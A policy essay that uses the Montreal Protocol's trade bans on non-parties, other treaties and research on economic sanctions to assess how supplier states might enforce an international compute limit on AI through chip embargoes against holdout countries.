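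Paragraph 4 required the parties to consider a much broader ban, on products made with the chemicals but not containing them. This could have covered anything from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty's expert panel reported in 1993 that finding traces would be possible but very expensive for some products, and impossible for others, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties concluded that such a ban was not feasible "at this stage", and they have never adopted one. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, on goods made with AI from uncertified countries, would face the same detection problem.

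Paragraphs 5 to 7 deal with technology. Parties must discourage exports of the technology for making and using the chemicals, and must not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of equipment that would help a non-party produce them. Recycling equipment and substitutes are exempt. These rules are weaker than the bans on the chemicals themselves, whereas MIRI's draft agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips.

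Paragraph 8 lets parties trade as usual with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it is obeying the limits and has reported data to show it. The 1987 wording allowed only imports from such a non-party, and the amended wording also allows exports to it.

Colombia used this exemption because it had not finished joining the treaty when the export ban was about to start on 1 January 1993. At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties noted that Colombia was in full compliance and had submitted its data. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia between 1 January and the treaty's entry into force there, so its supplies did not have to stop. The parties also offered a provisional exemption to any other non-party that reported its compliance, with data, by 31 March 1993, according to ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992).

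Since then, parties have used the exemption for countries that were late to ratify an amendment, because paragraph 9 treats such a country as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment covers. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists Belgium, Poland and Portugal among them. A similar clause in a compute agreement could help with Taiwan, which could follow the rules and report its data without signing, as long as the clause did not require it to be a recognized state.

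Article 4 was meant to give countries a reason to join and to discourage companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty and exporting from there, which is a form of leakage. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. Some said the main purpose was to get as many countries as possible to join, while others said it was to stop factories from moving and that wider membership was a side effect.

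Paragraph 8 fits either account, since a country that obeys the limits neither harms the ozone layer nor gives CFC factories a place to avoid them. But the aim matters for a compute limit, because a ban that keeps chips from outsiders without getting any of them to join succeeds if it was meant to stop leakage and fails if it was meant to widen membership.

### How a threat of exclusion can bring everyone in

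The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard theory of trade bans on outsiders. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), he found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which delays its start until enough countries have joined. When the threat works, all countries join and none has to restrict trade.

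A numerical example shows why the clause is needed. Suppose joining a treaty costs a country 6, and being excluded costs it 1 for each tenth of the world market inside the treaty. If the parties hold three tenths of the market, staying out costs only 3, so the country stays out. At six tenths, the two costs are equal. Above that, the country is better off joining, and each country that joins makes exclusion more expensive for those still outside.

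A treaty that bans trade with outsiders can end up with no members or with every country as a member, because no country wants to be the first to join or to leave once all the others are in. A minimum participation clause solves the problem of going first. If the treaty takes effect only when its members hold more than 60% of the market, a country can sign early and have no obligations until enough others have signed. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it.

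Other numbers give different results:

- If a fund pays half the cost of joining, or a cheap substitute halves it, the tipping point falls from six tenths to three.
- If smugglers replace half of what the ban cuts off, exclusion costs at most 5, which is less than the cost of joining. The last countries then stay out however many others have joined.
- If joining costs 12, no ban can bring a country in, because exclusion can never cost it more than 10.

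*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) added retaliation to the theory. Earlier work assumed that outsiders would agree not to answer tariffs with their own tariffs, but Barrett and Dannenberg think no such promise is believable. When outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to a treaty is less likely to help. Even when full membership is still possible and best for everyone, a cautious government that doesn't know what others will do is safer staying out.

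They also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, in which players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a common good. Under one rule, a single vote created the link, while the other rule required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Players created the link more often under the single-vote rule, but they were then less likely to cooperate successfully, and they did better overall under the majority rule. This is a small piece of evidence against one supplier state starting an embargo alone to enforce a compute limit and hoping that others follow.

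The threat also has to be credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that Montreal's threat was credible because carrying it out would have prevented leakage. A party that had closed its own CFC plants had little wish to import CFCs from a country that had not. Its import ban would have protected its own companies, so they had no reason to lobby against it. A chip embargo, by contrast, reduces sales for companies in the state that imposes it. MIRI's proposed ban on AI services from non-parties is closer to Montreal's in this respect.

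Barrett and Dannenberg's model assumes identical countries, and results can change when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and pollution damage. In its calculations, threatening an embargo sometimes held a global agreement together, but under other assumptions the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. The supplier states and China differ greatly, so the tipping example shows only that a threat could work on them.

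### What brought countries into the Protocol

Barrett writes that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions never had to be imposed because the threat was enough. The bans did take legal effect on schedule, and Colombia needed an exemption from them, but they soon applied to few countries. By 1997 only 24 countries were outside the protocol. Together they had about 120 million people and did not produce or consume significant amounts of the chemicals.

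It is harder to say how much of this was due to the threat of trade bans, because countries had several other reasons to join. The OECD lists public concern about the ozone layer, financial and technical help, extra time for developing countries, and clear signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out. It concludes that nobody can separate the effects.

The timing suggests that the bans were not enough by themselves. The 1987 text included both the bans and a ten-year grace period for developing countries that used little of the chemicals, yet apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's people, said openly that they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

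At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties created what became the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion. Membership grew rapidly after the London meeting. According to the OECD, the Fund brought in India and China, and the trade bans then made it in the interest of practically every other country to follow.

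South Korea is the best evidence that the bans mattered. Its factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of its adaptation costs were also much higher than what it could expect from the Fund. But South Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, largely to markets that Article 4 might have closed, and it joined in 1992.

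Much of the danger to those exports came from paragraph 4, the proposed ban on products made with CFCs. The parties dropped that idea the year after South Korea joined, so the threat may have worked partly because nobody yet knew it was impractical. A compute coalition might benefit somewhat from a similar threat against AI services, but only until outsiders realized that the coalition could not carry it out.

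Statistical studies point in the same direction. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join or wait, and uses the actual dates to estimate whether one country's ratification speeds up or delays another's. For the Montreal Protocol, each ratification sped up others. This shortened the average time to ratification by 12 percent, or 208 days, according to *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of such research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022). Economic ties seemed to matter most among the explanations Wagner tested, which included reputation and fairness, and trade relationships reduced the time to ratify by 11 percent.

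These figures imply an average wait of nearly five years, so seven months is a modest gain. Because every country eventually joined, the study can show that trade ties made countries join sooner, but not that the bans brought in any country that would otherwise never have joined.

Bellelli and colleagues also describe Eric Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries. A country's imports and exports helped predict its ratification of the three treaties that restrict trade, including Montreal, but not of the other three. This is consistent with trade restrictions influencing ratification, though six treaties are a small sample. In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying Montreal. If they are right, few countries stayed out to benefit without complying, so the bans had less free riding to deter than a ban on AI holdouts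 would.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs made joining the Montreal Protocol less costly for everyone. In October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years if it had suitable incentives. Some companies saved money by replacing CFCs, although industry had argued that the change would be slow and expensive. Texas Instruments changed how it made electronics and cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year. People still disagree about whether the treaty led companies to develop the substitutes or whether they already had them. Barrett, who calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", notes that the treaty gave CFC producers a new market to replace the one it closed, and these companies were also the best placed to make the substitutes.

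The grace period made joining even easier, but it delayed cuts. China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95 percent between 1986 and 1994, while the European Union's fell by 88 percent. China had joined by 1994, but the treaty did not yet require it to cut anything. The ten-year delay did limited harm to the ozone layer because most developing countries had started from a low level of consumption. Giving a new member of a compute agreement ten years to build AI systems without limits would defeat the agreement's purpose.

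Setting limits by past production also rewarded countries for producing more before the negotiations. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund found evidence in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2003) that this happened and that it raised the world's total CFC production. A compute agreement that allotted chips according to what each country already owned would similarly reward countries for buying more chips beforehand, and talks about such an agreement could start a rush to buy them.

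### Smuggling and secret production

Once nearly every country had joined, most of the cheating took place among members, where a ban on trade with outsiders could not stop it. Developed countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes at the end of 1995, but people there still owned millions of refrigerators and air conditioners that needed them. Developing countries were still allowed to make CFCs, and Russia and some of its neighbors were behind schedule in phasing them out. For a time, CFCs were reportedly second only to cocaine in street value in Miami, and by 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year.

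Smugglers hid their shipments among legal ones. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, so they labeled new CFCs as recycled. They also declared shipments as passing through a country, then sold them there. In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license its imports and exports, so that import and export records could be compared. They also barred any party still producing a chemical after the phase-out deadline from exporting used supplies of it. However, they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up licensing.

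Later violations involved secret production. Countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, by 2010. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures the gas at stations around the world, and its concentration should have kept falling at a steady or growing rate. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The simplest explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Air samples from Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases from East Asia, which suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from there too.

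A second team used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which lie downwind of China for part of the year. They recorded when CFC-11 rose above its background level, then used weather models to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 they traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China's government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

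China was a party to the Montreal Protocol, and the other parties did not cut off its trade. Publicity and China's own police work ended most of the illegal CFC-11 production. It is encouraging that scientists detected the violation without inspecting any factories. But they took about five years to report it, and they could detect it only because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample. A secret training run releases nothing comparable, and although satellites may be able to detect its electricity use and heat, an ordinary data center shows the same signs.

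### Chemical weapons, waste and wildlife

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a better comparison where security is concerned. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses, and restricts trade with non-parties accordingly:

- **Schedule 1** consists mostly of weapons such as sarin and their immediate ingredients. Parties may transfer them only to other parties, in small amounts and for a few permitted purposes.
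- **Schedule 2** includes chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Parties have had to refuse to trade these with non-parties since April 2000.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. A party may sell them to a non-party only with a certificate that promises peaceful use.

These bans gave commercial companies a reason to support the treaty. Before the US Senate voted on it in 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in export sales, and the United States ratified it days before it took effect. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of military strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.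 The trade bans seem to have mattered to countries with a chemical industry to protect, but not to governments that thought they might need the weapons or the option of making them.

Exceptions can weaken such bans. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste forbids trade in waste with non-parties, but it lets a party make a separate agreement with an outsider if the environmental standards in it are high enough. The United States has never joined, and it trades waste with other rich countries under such agreements. In *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, de Anzizu (2023) considers it a weakness that Basel's secretariat does not check how these exceptions are used.

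The treaty on trade in endangered species, known as CITES, allows trade with non-parties that issue documents comparable to its own permits. Wildlife traders exploited this by routing forbidden goods through non-parties to make them look legal. In 1994 the parties responded by accepting such documents only from countries that had told the secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. A compute agreement that copied paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol would need similar checks, or outsiders could obtain chips by falsely reporting that they were obeying the limit.

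### The institutions behind Montreal's bans

The Protocol has several central bodies, so it would be poor evidence that trade bans can work without one. Customs officers in each country enforce the bans, but the parties decide together who gets an exemption. The parties also tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and these changes bind every member after six months without new ratifications. A secretariat collects data, expert panels report on science and technology, and the Multilateral Fund has an executive committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries.

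An Implementation Committee of ten countries handles compliance. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that it had also examined the data of non-parties that wanted exemptions. The committee can only ask questions, publicize problems and make recommendations to the full meeting. It invited 16 members to explain why they kept failing to report their data. Four did not cooperate, but questioning the others had an effect, and half of them brought data with them or sent it shortly before the meeting.

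Funding strengthened enforcement. The parties once threatened to withdraw Mauritania's support from the Fund and got results almost immediately. When Russia, Belarus and Ukraine could not meet their deadlines, a separate international fund offered to pay for the necessary projects, but only after the Committee had approved each country's plan. Victor explains that the parties did not give the Committee stronger powers partly because some governments were unsure they could comply themselves.

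The Committee's approach suits countries that want to comply but have practical difficulties. Israel, for example, reported itself for using 4.33 tons of a restricted group of chemicals in 2024, when its limit was 1.6 tons, according to UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations*. A patient committee would be much less useful against a government that deliberately exceeded a compute limit and expected to gain from it.

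### Where compute resembles CFCs

Compute resembles CFCs in several ways that matter for a trade ban:

- Only some countries produce it, and others depend on them for supplies.
- Harm can cross borders, so a few outsiders can undo some of what the members achieve.
- Companies could move the restricted activity to countries outside the agreement.
- Customs officers can inspect the physical good, but usually cannot tell whether someone used it to make something else.
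- Equipment that people already own keeps its value after a ban, which creates demand for smuggled goods or rewards those who stockpiled.

Chip supply is also much more concentrated than CFC supply was. South Korea was close to making all its own CFCs within a few years, but no outsider could do the same with advanced chips today. In the tipping example, the outcome depends on the share of the market inside the treaty, and the supplier states already hold most of the market. A compute agreement could therefore start above its tipping point with very few members, while the Montreal Protocol needed members that accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption.

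Most of the other differences make a compute limit harder to enforce. Refrigerator owners don't care which gas keeps their food cold, so a good substitute ended most of the demand for CFCs. A government that wants frontier AI has no harmless substitute for chips. The closest is an algorithm that needs fewer of them, which helps outsiders get around the limit. Companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements, but Nvidia and TSMC have nothing to sell an excluded customer instead of chips.

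The two treaties could also withstand very different amounts of cheating. Ozone loss depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, so the 20,000 tonnes that smugglers moved each year slowed the recovery without preventing it. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence could kill everyone, a single project could make a compute limit fail. If the danger is a more gradual arms race, occasional violations would matter less and the Montreal Protocol would be a better guide.

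The largest difference may be how much a country gives up by joining. No government thought its survival depended on CFCs, and the Fund could pay most of what it cost a poor country to stop using them. Rich members could also compensate a country for lost income from AI, perhaps with the cheap access to models that O'Keefe proposes. But a government that expects AI to decide its next war is more like the countries that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it may value AI more than anything the supplier states can offer or withhold.

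## What research on economic sanctions says about AI holdouts

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid meant to change another government's behavior. Governments have often used them against states determined not to give in. Researchers have collected well over a thousand cases, and their estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 5 percent to 56 percent.

None of these cases involved a compute limit, so they are evidence by analogy. Most of the research is also about whether sanctions changed a government's policy, which a chip embargo may not need to do.

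### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threats against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so there are 204 observations. The researchers gave each observation two scores out of four, one for how far the sender, the state using the sanctions, got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. A case can therefore count as a success if the goal was only partly achieved and sanctions made only a modest contribution.

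By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of the observations. The rate was 51 percent when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30 percent when it wanted to bring down a government, weaken an adversary's military or force some other major change. Joining a compute limit could be a modest or a major change, depending on how much a country expects from AI.

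An earlier edition of this work counted 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape (1997) re-examined those successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepting one only if the target made a significant concession after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if nothing else explained the concession better. Five cases passed. Pape attributed 18 of the others to military force. India's 1948 sanctions on Hyderabad, for example, had counted as a success, but Indian troops conquered the state in four days. Of the remaining 17, Pape found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as commercial disputes, and judged three impossible to decide.

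Most of the five remaining successes were small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed to keep three murderers in prison. Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China, after Indian sanctions and a domestic revolt. The fifth is the most relevant to AI, because South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced material for nuclear weapons.

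Kimberly Ann Elliott, who helped produce the original count, disputed the recoding, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Both sides try to separate the effect of sanctions from that of force. Hufbauer and colleagues count the sanctions on Panama in the late 1980s as a failure because the American invasion mattered far more. Pape thinks they should have made this correction much more often.

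The disagreement over how to count successful sanctions matters for a compute limit because MIRI's draft agreement would let members bomb a holdout's hardware as a last resort. A government that gave in under that plan might be responding to the threat of bombing rather than to the trade restrictions. If the supplier states have only their export laws, Pape's stricter test is the better one because it doesn't credit sanctions with concessions that force may explain.

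Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched newspapers and news archives for a wider range of cases. They found 1,412, including 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Nearly half of the 1,412 were trade disputes, which Pape would leave out.

Sanctions succeeded in 27 percent of the cases in these data, if success means that the target gave in at least partly. Counting negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually gives something up too, raises the rate to 41 percent. Excluding the 388 cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome raises the two rates to 38 and 56 percent. The same data can therefore be used to argue that sanctions usually fail or that they usually work.

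In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, the newest of the large datasets, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) describe 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. They score each political goal separately, as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or ongoing. Governments seldom lift sanctions, so a record share of cases is now ongoing. Counting those cases as failures gives a much lower success rate than leaving them out. It is hard to say which is right, because sanctions from 2022 may still work, but an embargo that has gone on for decades probably won't.

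| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000; few are threats alone | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990; 85 after exclusions | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% of 115, or 6% of 85 |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005; 567 are threats alone | Target gives in at least partly; a looser version adds settlements | 27% to 56% |
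| Yalcin and colleagues | 1,547 cases, 1950–2023; no threats | A separate score for each goal | Depends on the goal and on the treatment of ongoing cases |

These rates are averages across disputes about prisoners, coups, tariffs and wars, and they depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose to include, so none of them is the chance that a particular AI holdout would give in.

### The governments that give in before anyone sanctions them

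A government that expects sanctions to hurt may change its policy before they start, and a dataset of imposed sanctions will not include that case. Suppose 20 governments would stay out of a compute limit if there were no penalty. The supplier states announce that in a year they will cut off chips to every country that has not joined, and 14 of the 20 join before the deadline. The suppliers sanction the other six, and two of those give in later.

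If 20 governments are threatened with sanctions, 14 comply before the deadline, and two of the other six give in after sanctions are imposed, then 80 percent have complied. A researcher who records only imposed sanctions will find two successes in six cases, a rate of 33 percent. A more convincing threat could raise compliance but lower the recorded rate. If 17 governments complied before the deadline, only the three most determined would be left, and perhaps none of them would give in. The recorded rate would then be zero, although 85 percent had complied.

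Research on economic sanctions is subject to selection bias. Researchers see only the cases in which the threat of sanctions has already failed, and those cases are unusually hard.

The 80 percent figure also has a problem. It assumes that all 14 governments joined because of the threat. If ten of them were going to join anyway, perhaps for the subsidies, there were only ten real holdouts, and the threat and the sanctions together changed the minds of six, or 60 percent. In practice nobody knows which governments would have joined anyway, so it is as easy to overestimate the effect of a threat as to underestimate it.

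Morgan and colleagues collected data on threats partly to deal with selection bias. When they count settlements as successes, 262 of their 576 successes, or 45 percent, came before the sender imposed any sanctions. If unresolved cases count as failures, the success rate was about 46 percent where governments only threatened sanctions and about 37 percent where they imposed them. Selection bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is not large.

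Even these data leave out countries that comply with a standing threat. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues include a country only once it breaks such a law, because otherwise nearly every country in the world would count as a success for a threat that was irrelevant to it. The rule is sensible, but a ban on chip sales to non-parties would be the same kind of threat, and data collected this way would leave out the governments that joined quietly because of it.

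### Nuclear weapons programs that never started

The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for this missing effect in the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). In 1976 the United States began making its military and economic support conditional on countries forgoing nuclear weapons. Congress soon made the threat more believable by writing sanctions into law.

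In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller finds that sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), shows that this deterrence worked on states that depended on the United States. Those states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and Miller attributes much of the fall in new programs to this.

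This explains why the sanctions that are actually imposed look so ineffective. A dependent state that expects sanctions doesn't start a program. The states that do start one mostly have little to lose from American sanctions, so sanctions against them fail. The exceptions are dependent states that underestimated the risk of sanctions. Miller uses the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can still stop a dependent state once it realizes its mistake.

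Taiwan also shows how much a success rate can depend on when researchers judge the outcome. Hufbauer and colleagues originally scored American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a success. Pape scored it as a failure because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Taiwan ended its weapons program in 1988, after more American pressure. A study of the whole period could call the policy a success even though the first attempt failed.

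In a roundtable published by ISSF, Julia MacDonald called Miller's emphasis on American sanctions convincing. But in the same years, more countries accepted international inspections and the Cold War ended. Comparing dependent states with independent ones partly accounts for these changes, since they affected both groups. It accounts less well for the fact that many dependent states were American allies. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb, so it might have held back without any threat of sanctions.

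The threat in the nuclear cases was also much bigger than a chip embargo, because South Korea and Taiwan stood to lose American support while facing hostile neighbors. A compute coalition that threatened only to withhold chips should not expect the same effect, even on equally dependent states.

Two of Miller's findings seem useful for enforcing a compute limit. The threat of sanctions has to be believable before a country builds up its stock of chips, because sanctions have done badly against programs already under way. An export ban written into each supplier's law would be more believable than a warning from whichever government was in office.

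What a country gains by giving in also matters, as Schelling argued about military threats. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions once a country agrees to a deal. The paper adds that the United States may sometimes have to lift sanctions it imposed for other reasons, so that the country gains enough from the deal.

### Whether coalitions need an institution

Supplier states that want to withhold chips together must first persuade one another to do so. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Lisa Martin studied how governments do this in 99 sanctions cases since 1945, and examined four in detail, including British sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. She concludes that other governments join when they believe the leading state is committed, which it can show by working through an international institution and accepting costs of its own. The United States would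 therefore be more likely to persuade the Netherlands to give up sales of ASML's machines if it first gave up some of Nvidia's sales.

Martin's study explains how coalitions form, but not whether their targets give in. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reports that, surprisingly, repeated early statistical tests found that sanctions with more international cooperation did no better than those with less, or even did worse.

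A sanctions coalition may fail because its members want different things from the target and so bargain badly, or because members promise to cooperate and then let their companies trade. Drezner found that the second problem, poor enforcement, was the main one, and that an international organization's support helps to prevent it. Coalitions do better than states acting alone only when they have that support.

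Hufbauer and colleagues provide only weak evidence that sanctions work better when the sender and target both belong to an organization that backs them. This was the case in 21 percent of successes and 22 percent of failures, so it made no difference overall. The gap was wider when the goal was to weaken a military, at 22 and 10 percent, but those figures represent only two of nine successes and two of 20 failures.

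Newer data led to a different conclusion. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used the first version of the data on threats and found that sanctions by several states work more often than sanctions by one. The size of the difference depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an institution is involved. In the expanded data of Morgan and colleagues, 51 percent of multilateral sanctions succeed by the strict definition, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones.

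A gap of 20 points is substantial, but cooperation may not explain all of it. Governments may find partners more easily when the target is weak and unpopular, which would make coalitions look more effective than they are. They may also seek partners mainly when the task is hard, which would have the opposite effect. Hufbauer and colleagues think this second pattern is common, because a state with modest goals seldom needs help.

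Bryan Early, another political scientist, argues in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that small organizations such as the European Union should be much better than the United Nations at getting their members to cooperate on sanctions. The supplier states would also be a small group.

This research therefore supports a modest version of the case for a common institution. A body that held the supplier states to their promises would probably make an embargo more effective. It would not need to include every country or have its own inspectors, although a compute limit may need inspectors for other reasons.

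### Third countries that undercut sanctions

Countries that never agreed to the sanctions can also undermine them. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early finds that sanctions rarely succeed when other states give the target a lot of trade or aid. Some states do this for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did when it supported Cuba, and others do it for profit, as the United Arab Emirates has done by trading with Iran.

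Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* studied 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to undercut them through trade. Commercial motives explained the results better than political rivalry did. An ally's companies may also have less to fear, since governments are reluctant to punish their friends.

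In the older data, too, sanctions failed more often when the target had outside help. Hufbauer and colleagues found that targets received such help in 23 percent of failures and 11 percent of successes. Cases with help from another major power lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six years for cases without it. The help may have prolonged these cases, but a long dispute also gives a rival more time to step in.

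Russia is the largest recent example. Using a standard model that accounts for each country's overall trade and for lasting ties between pairs of countries, Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with other countries. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than the model would predict from diversion alone, which suggests that trading with them became cheaper or easier. Yalcin and colleagues think this could offset Russia's losses, or even leave it better off, but they advise caution because wartime trade figures may be unreliable.

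AI chips are harder to replace than most of what Russia buys. Turkey can sell Russia its own washing machines, but it cannot make a substitute for an Nvidia processor. It could only pass on chips bought from the suppliers or their customers. The supplier states therefore have more control over third countries than most states that impose sanctions, because they can also stop selling to the reseller. They would have to be willing to cut off friendly states, which Early's results suggest are the most likely to resell.

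### Changing a policy or taking away the means

Pape distinguishes two uses of economic pressure that people often call by the same name. One is coercion, which makes a policy so costly that a government abandons it, and the other is denial, which takes away what the government needs to carry the policy out, whether or not it changes its mind. He uses "economic warfare" for attempts to weaken an enemy's whole economy for military purposes, and "strategic embargo" for withholding particular critical goods. He does not count a strategic embargo as a sanction, because it doesn't depend on how the target responds.

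The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War was meant to work as both coercion and economic warfare. Pape judges that it failed as coercion, because hunger did not make Germans force their government to surrender, but that it succeeded as economic warfare by helping to defeat the German army.

A chip embargo could also succeed at denial and fail at coercion, or the reverse. If it kept a government below the limit for 30 years without persuading it to join, most sanctions datasets would record a failure. If another government joined under pressure but kept a secret data center, the embargo would look like a success in the data even though the limit had failed. The right measure of coercion is whether the holdout changed its policy, while denial should be measured by how much computing power the holdout has.

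Pape's figure of about 5 percent is therefore not evidence that a chip embargo would fail to keep chips from a holdout. Hufbauer and colleagues do include attempts to weaken an adversary's military, and they count nine successes in 29. But in seven of those nine, the sender also used or threatened force, or took covert action, so the successes are poor evidence of what trade measures can do alone.

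Coercion and denial call for different policies. Coercion tends to work early if it works at all. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and unsuccessful ones lasted 8.4 years. Denial has to continue for as long as the compute limit is in force.

Broad sanctions also work better than narrow ones. Sanctions that combined finance, imports and exports succeeded 40 percent of the time, while restrictions on trade alone succeeded 25 percent. A ban on AI chips is very narrow, so although it is well designed to keep a country from training large models, it may not hurt enough to make the country join.

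A leaky embargo can still coerce a country if it does enough economic harm, but it can't prevent a forbidden training run once enough chips for one get through. An embargo can therefore withstand more smuggling when the compute limit is high, because exceeding the limit takes more chips.

A coalition may find it hard to judge its own policy if it does not choose between making holdouts join and keeping them below the compute limit. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, report concerns that multiple or competing goals create unrealistic expectations of sanctions and make them less effective in the long term. If the supplier states promised that an embargo would make every holdout join, people might call it a failure and press to end it, even if it was keeping the holdouts below the limit.

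### A small state that depends on the suppliers

Sanctions research is most encouraging about small countries with few data centers, little money to build more, and friendly relations with the United States. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when the sender and target had been on cordial terms, compared with 19 percent when they had been antagonistic. Miller's work suggests that most countries of this kind would join before sanctions were imposed. Denying such a country chips would probably work too, since it could not make its own or easily pay a smuggler for 150,000 of them.

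It is less clear that withholding chips would persuade a holdout state. A country that wants few chips loses little when it can't buy them, so the pressure would have to come from the rest of its relationship with the supplier states. The evidence on dependent states concerns the loss of aid, trade and protection, so it only weakly supports conclusions about a ban on chips alone.

Such a country matters more as a place where others could get around the limit. It might let a foreign company build a data center on its territory or resell chips to a larger holdout. Early's finding about allies suggests that friendly governments may allow this when it is profitable. Signing the agreement would not prevent it unless the coalition checked what happened to the chips afterward.

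### A wealthy state that already has many chips

A rich country that stocks up on chips before joining is a much harder case. If it had 500,000 H100s when the coalition formed, it could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

Sanctions don't work nearly that fast. The sanctions that Hufbauer and colleagues counted as successes took more than four years on average. The five cases that Pape counted as clear successes and the three he judged undecided took 14 months on average. An embargo on new chips would come too late against a holdout, as it would against an American company that already had its chips.

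Miller's results point to the same problem, since sanctions have mostly failed against nuclear programs already under way. If anything, there is less time to stop a country from training AI. Opponents of a new nuclear program usually have years to apply pressure before it produces a weapon, but a country that has bought the chips and has capable engineers can start training at once.

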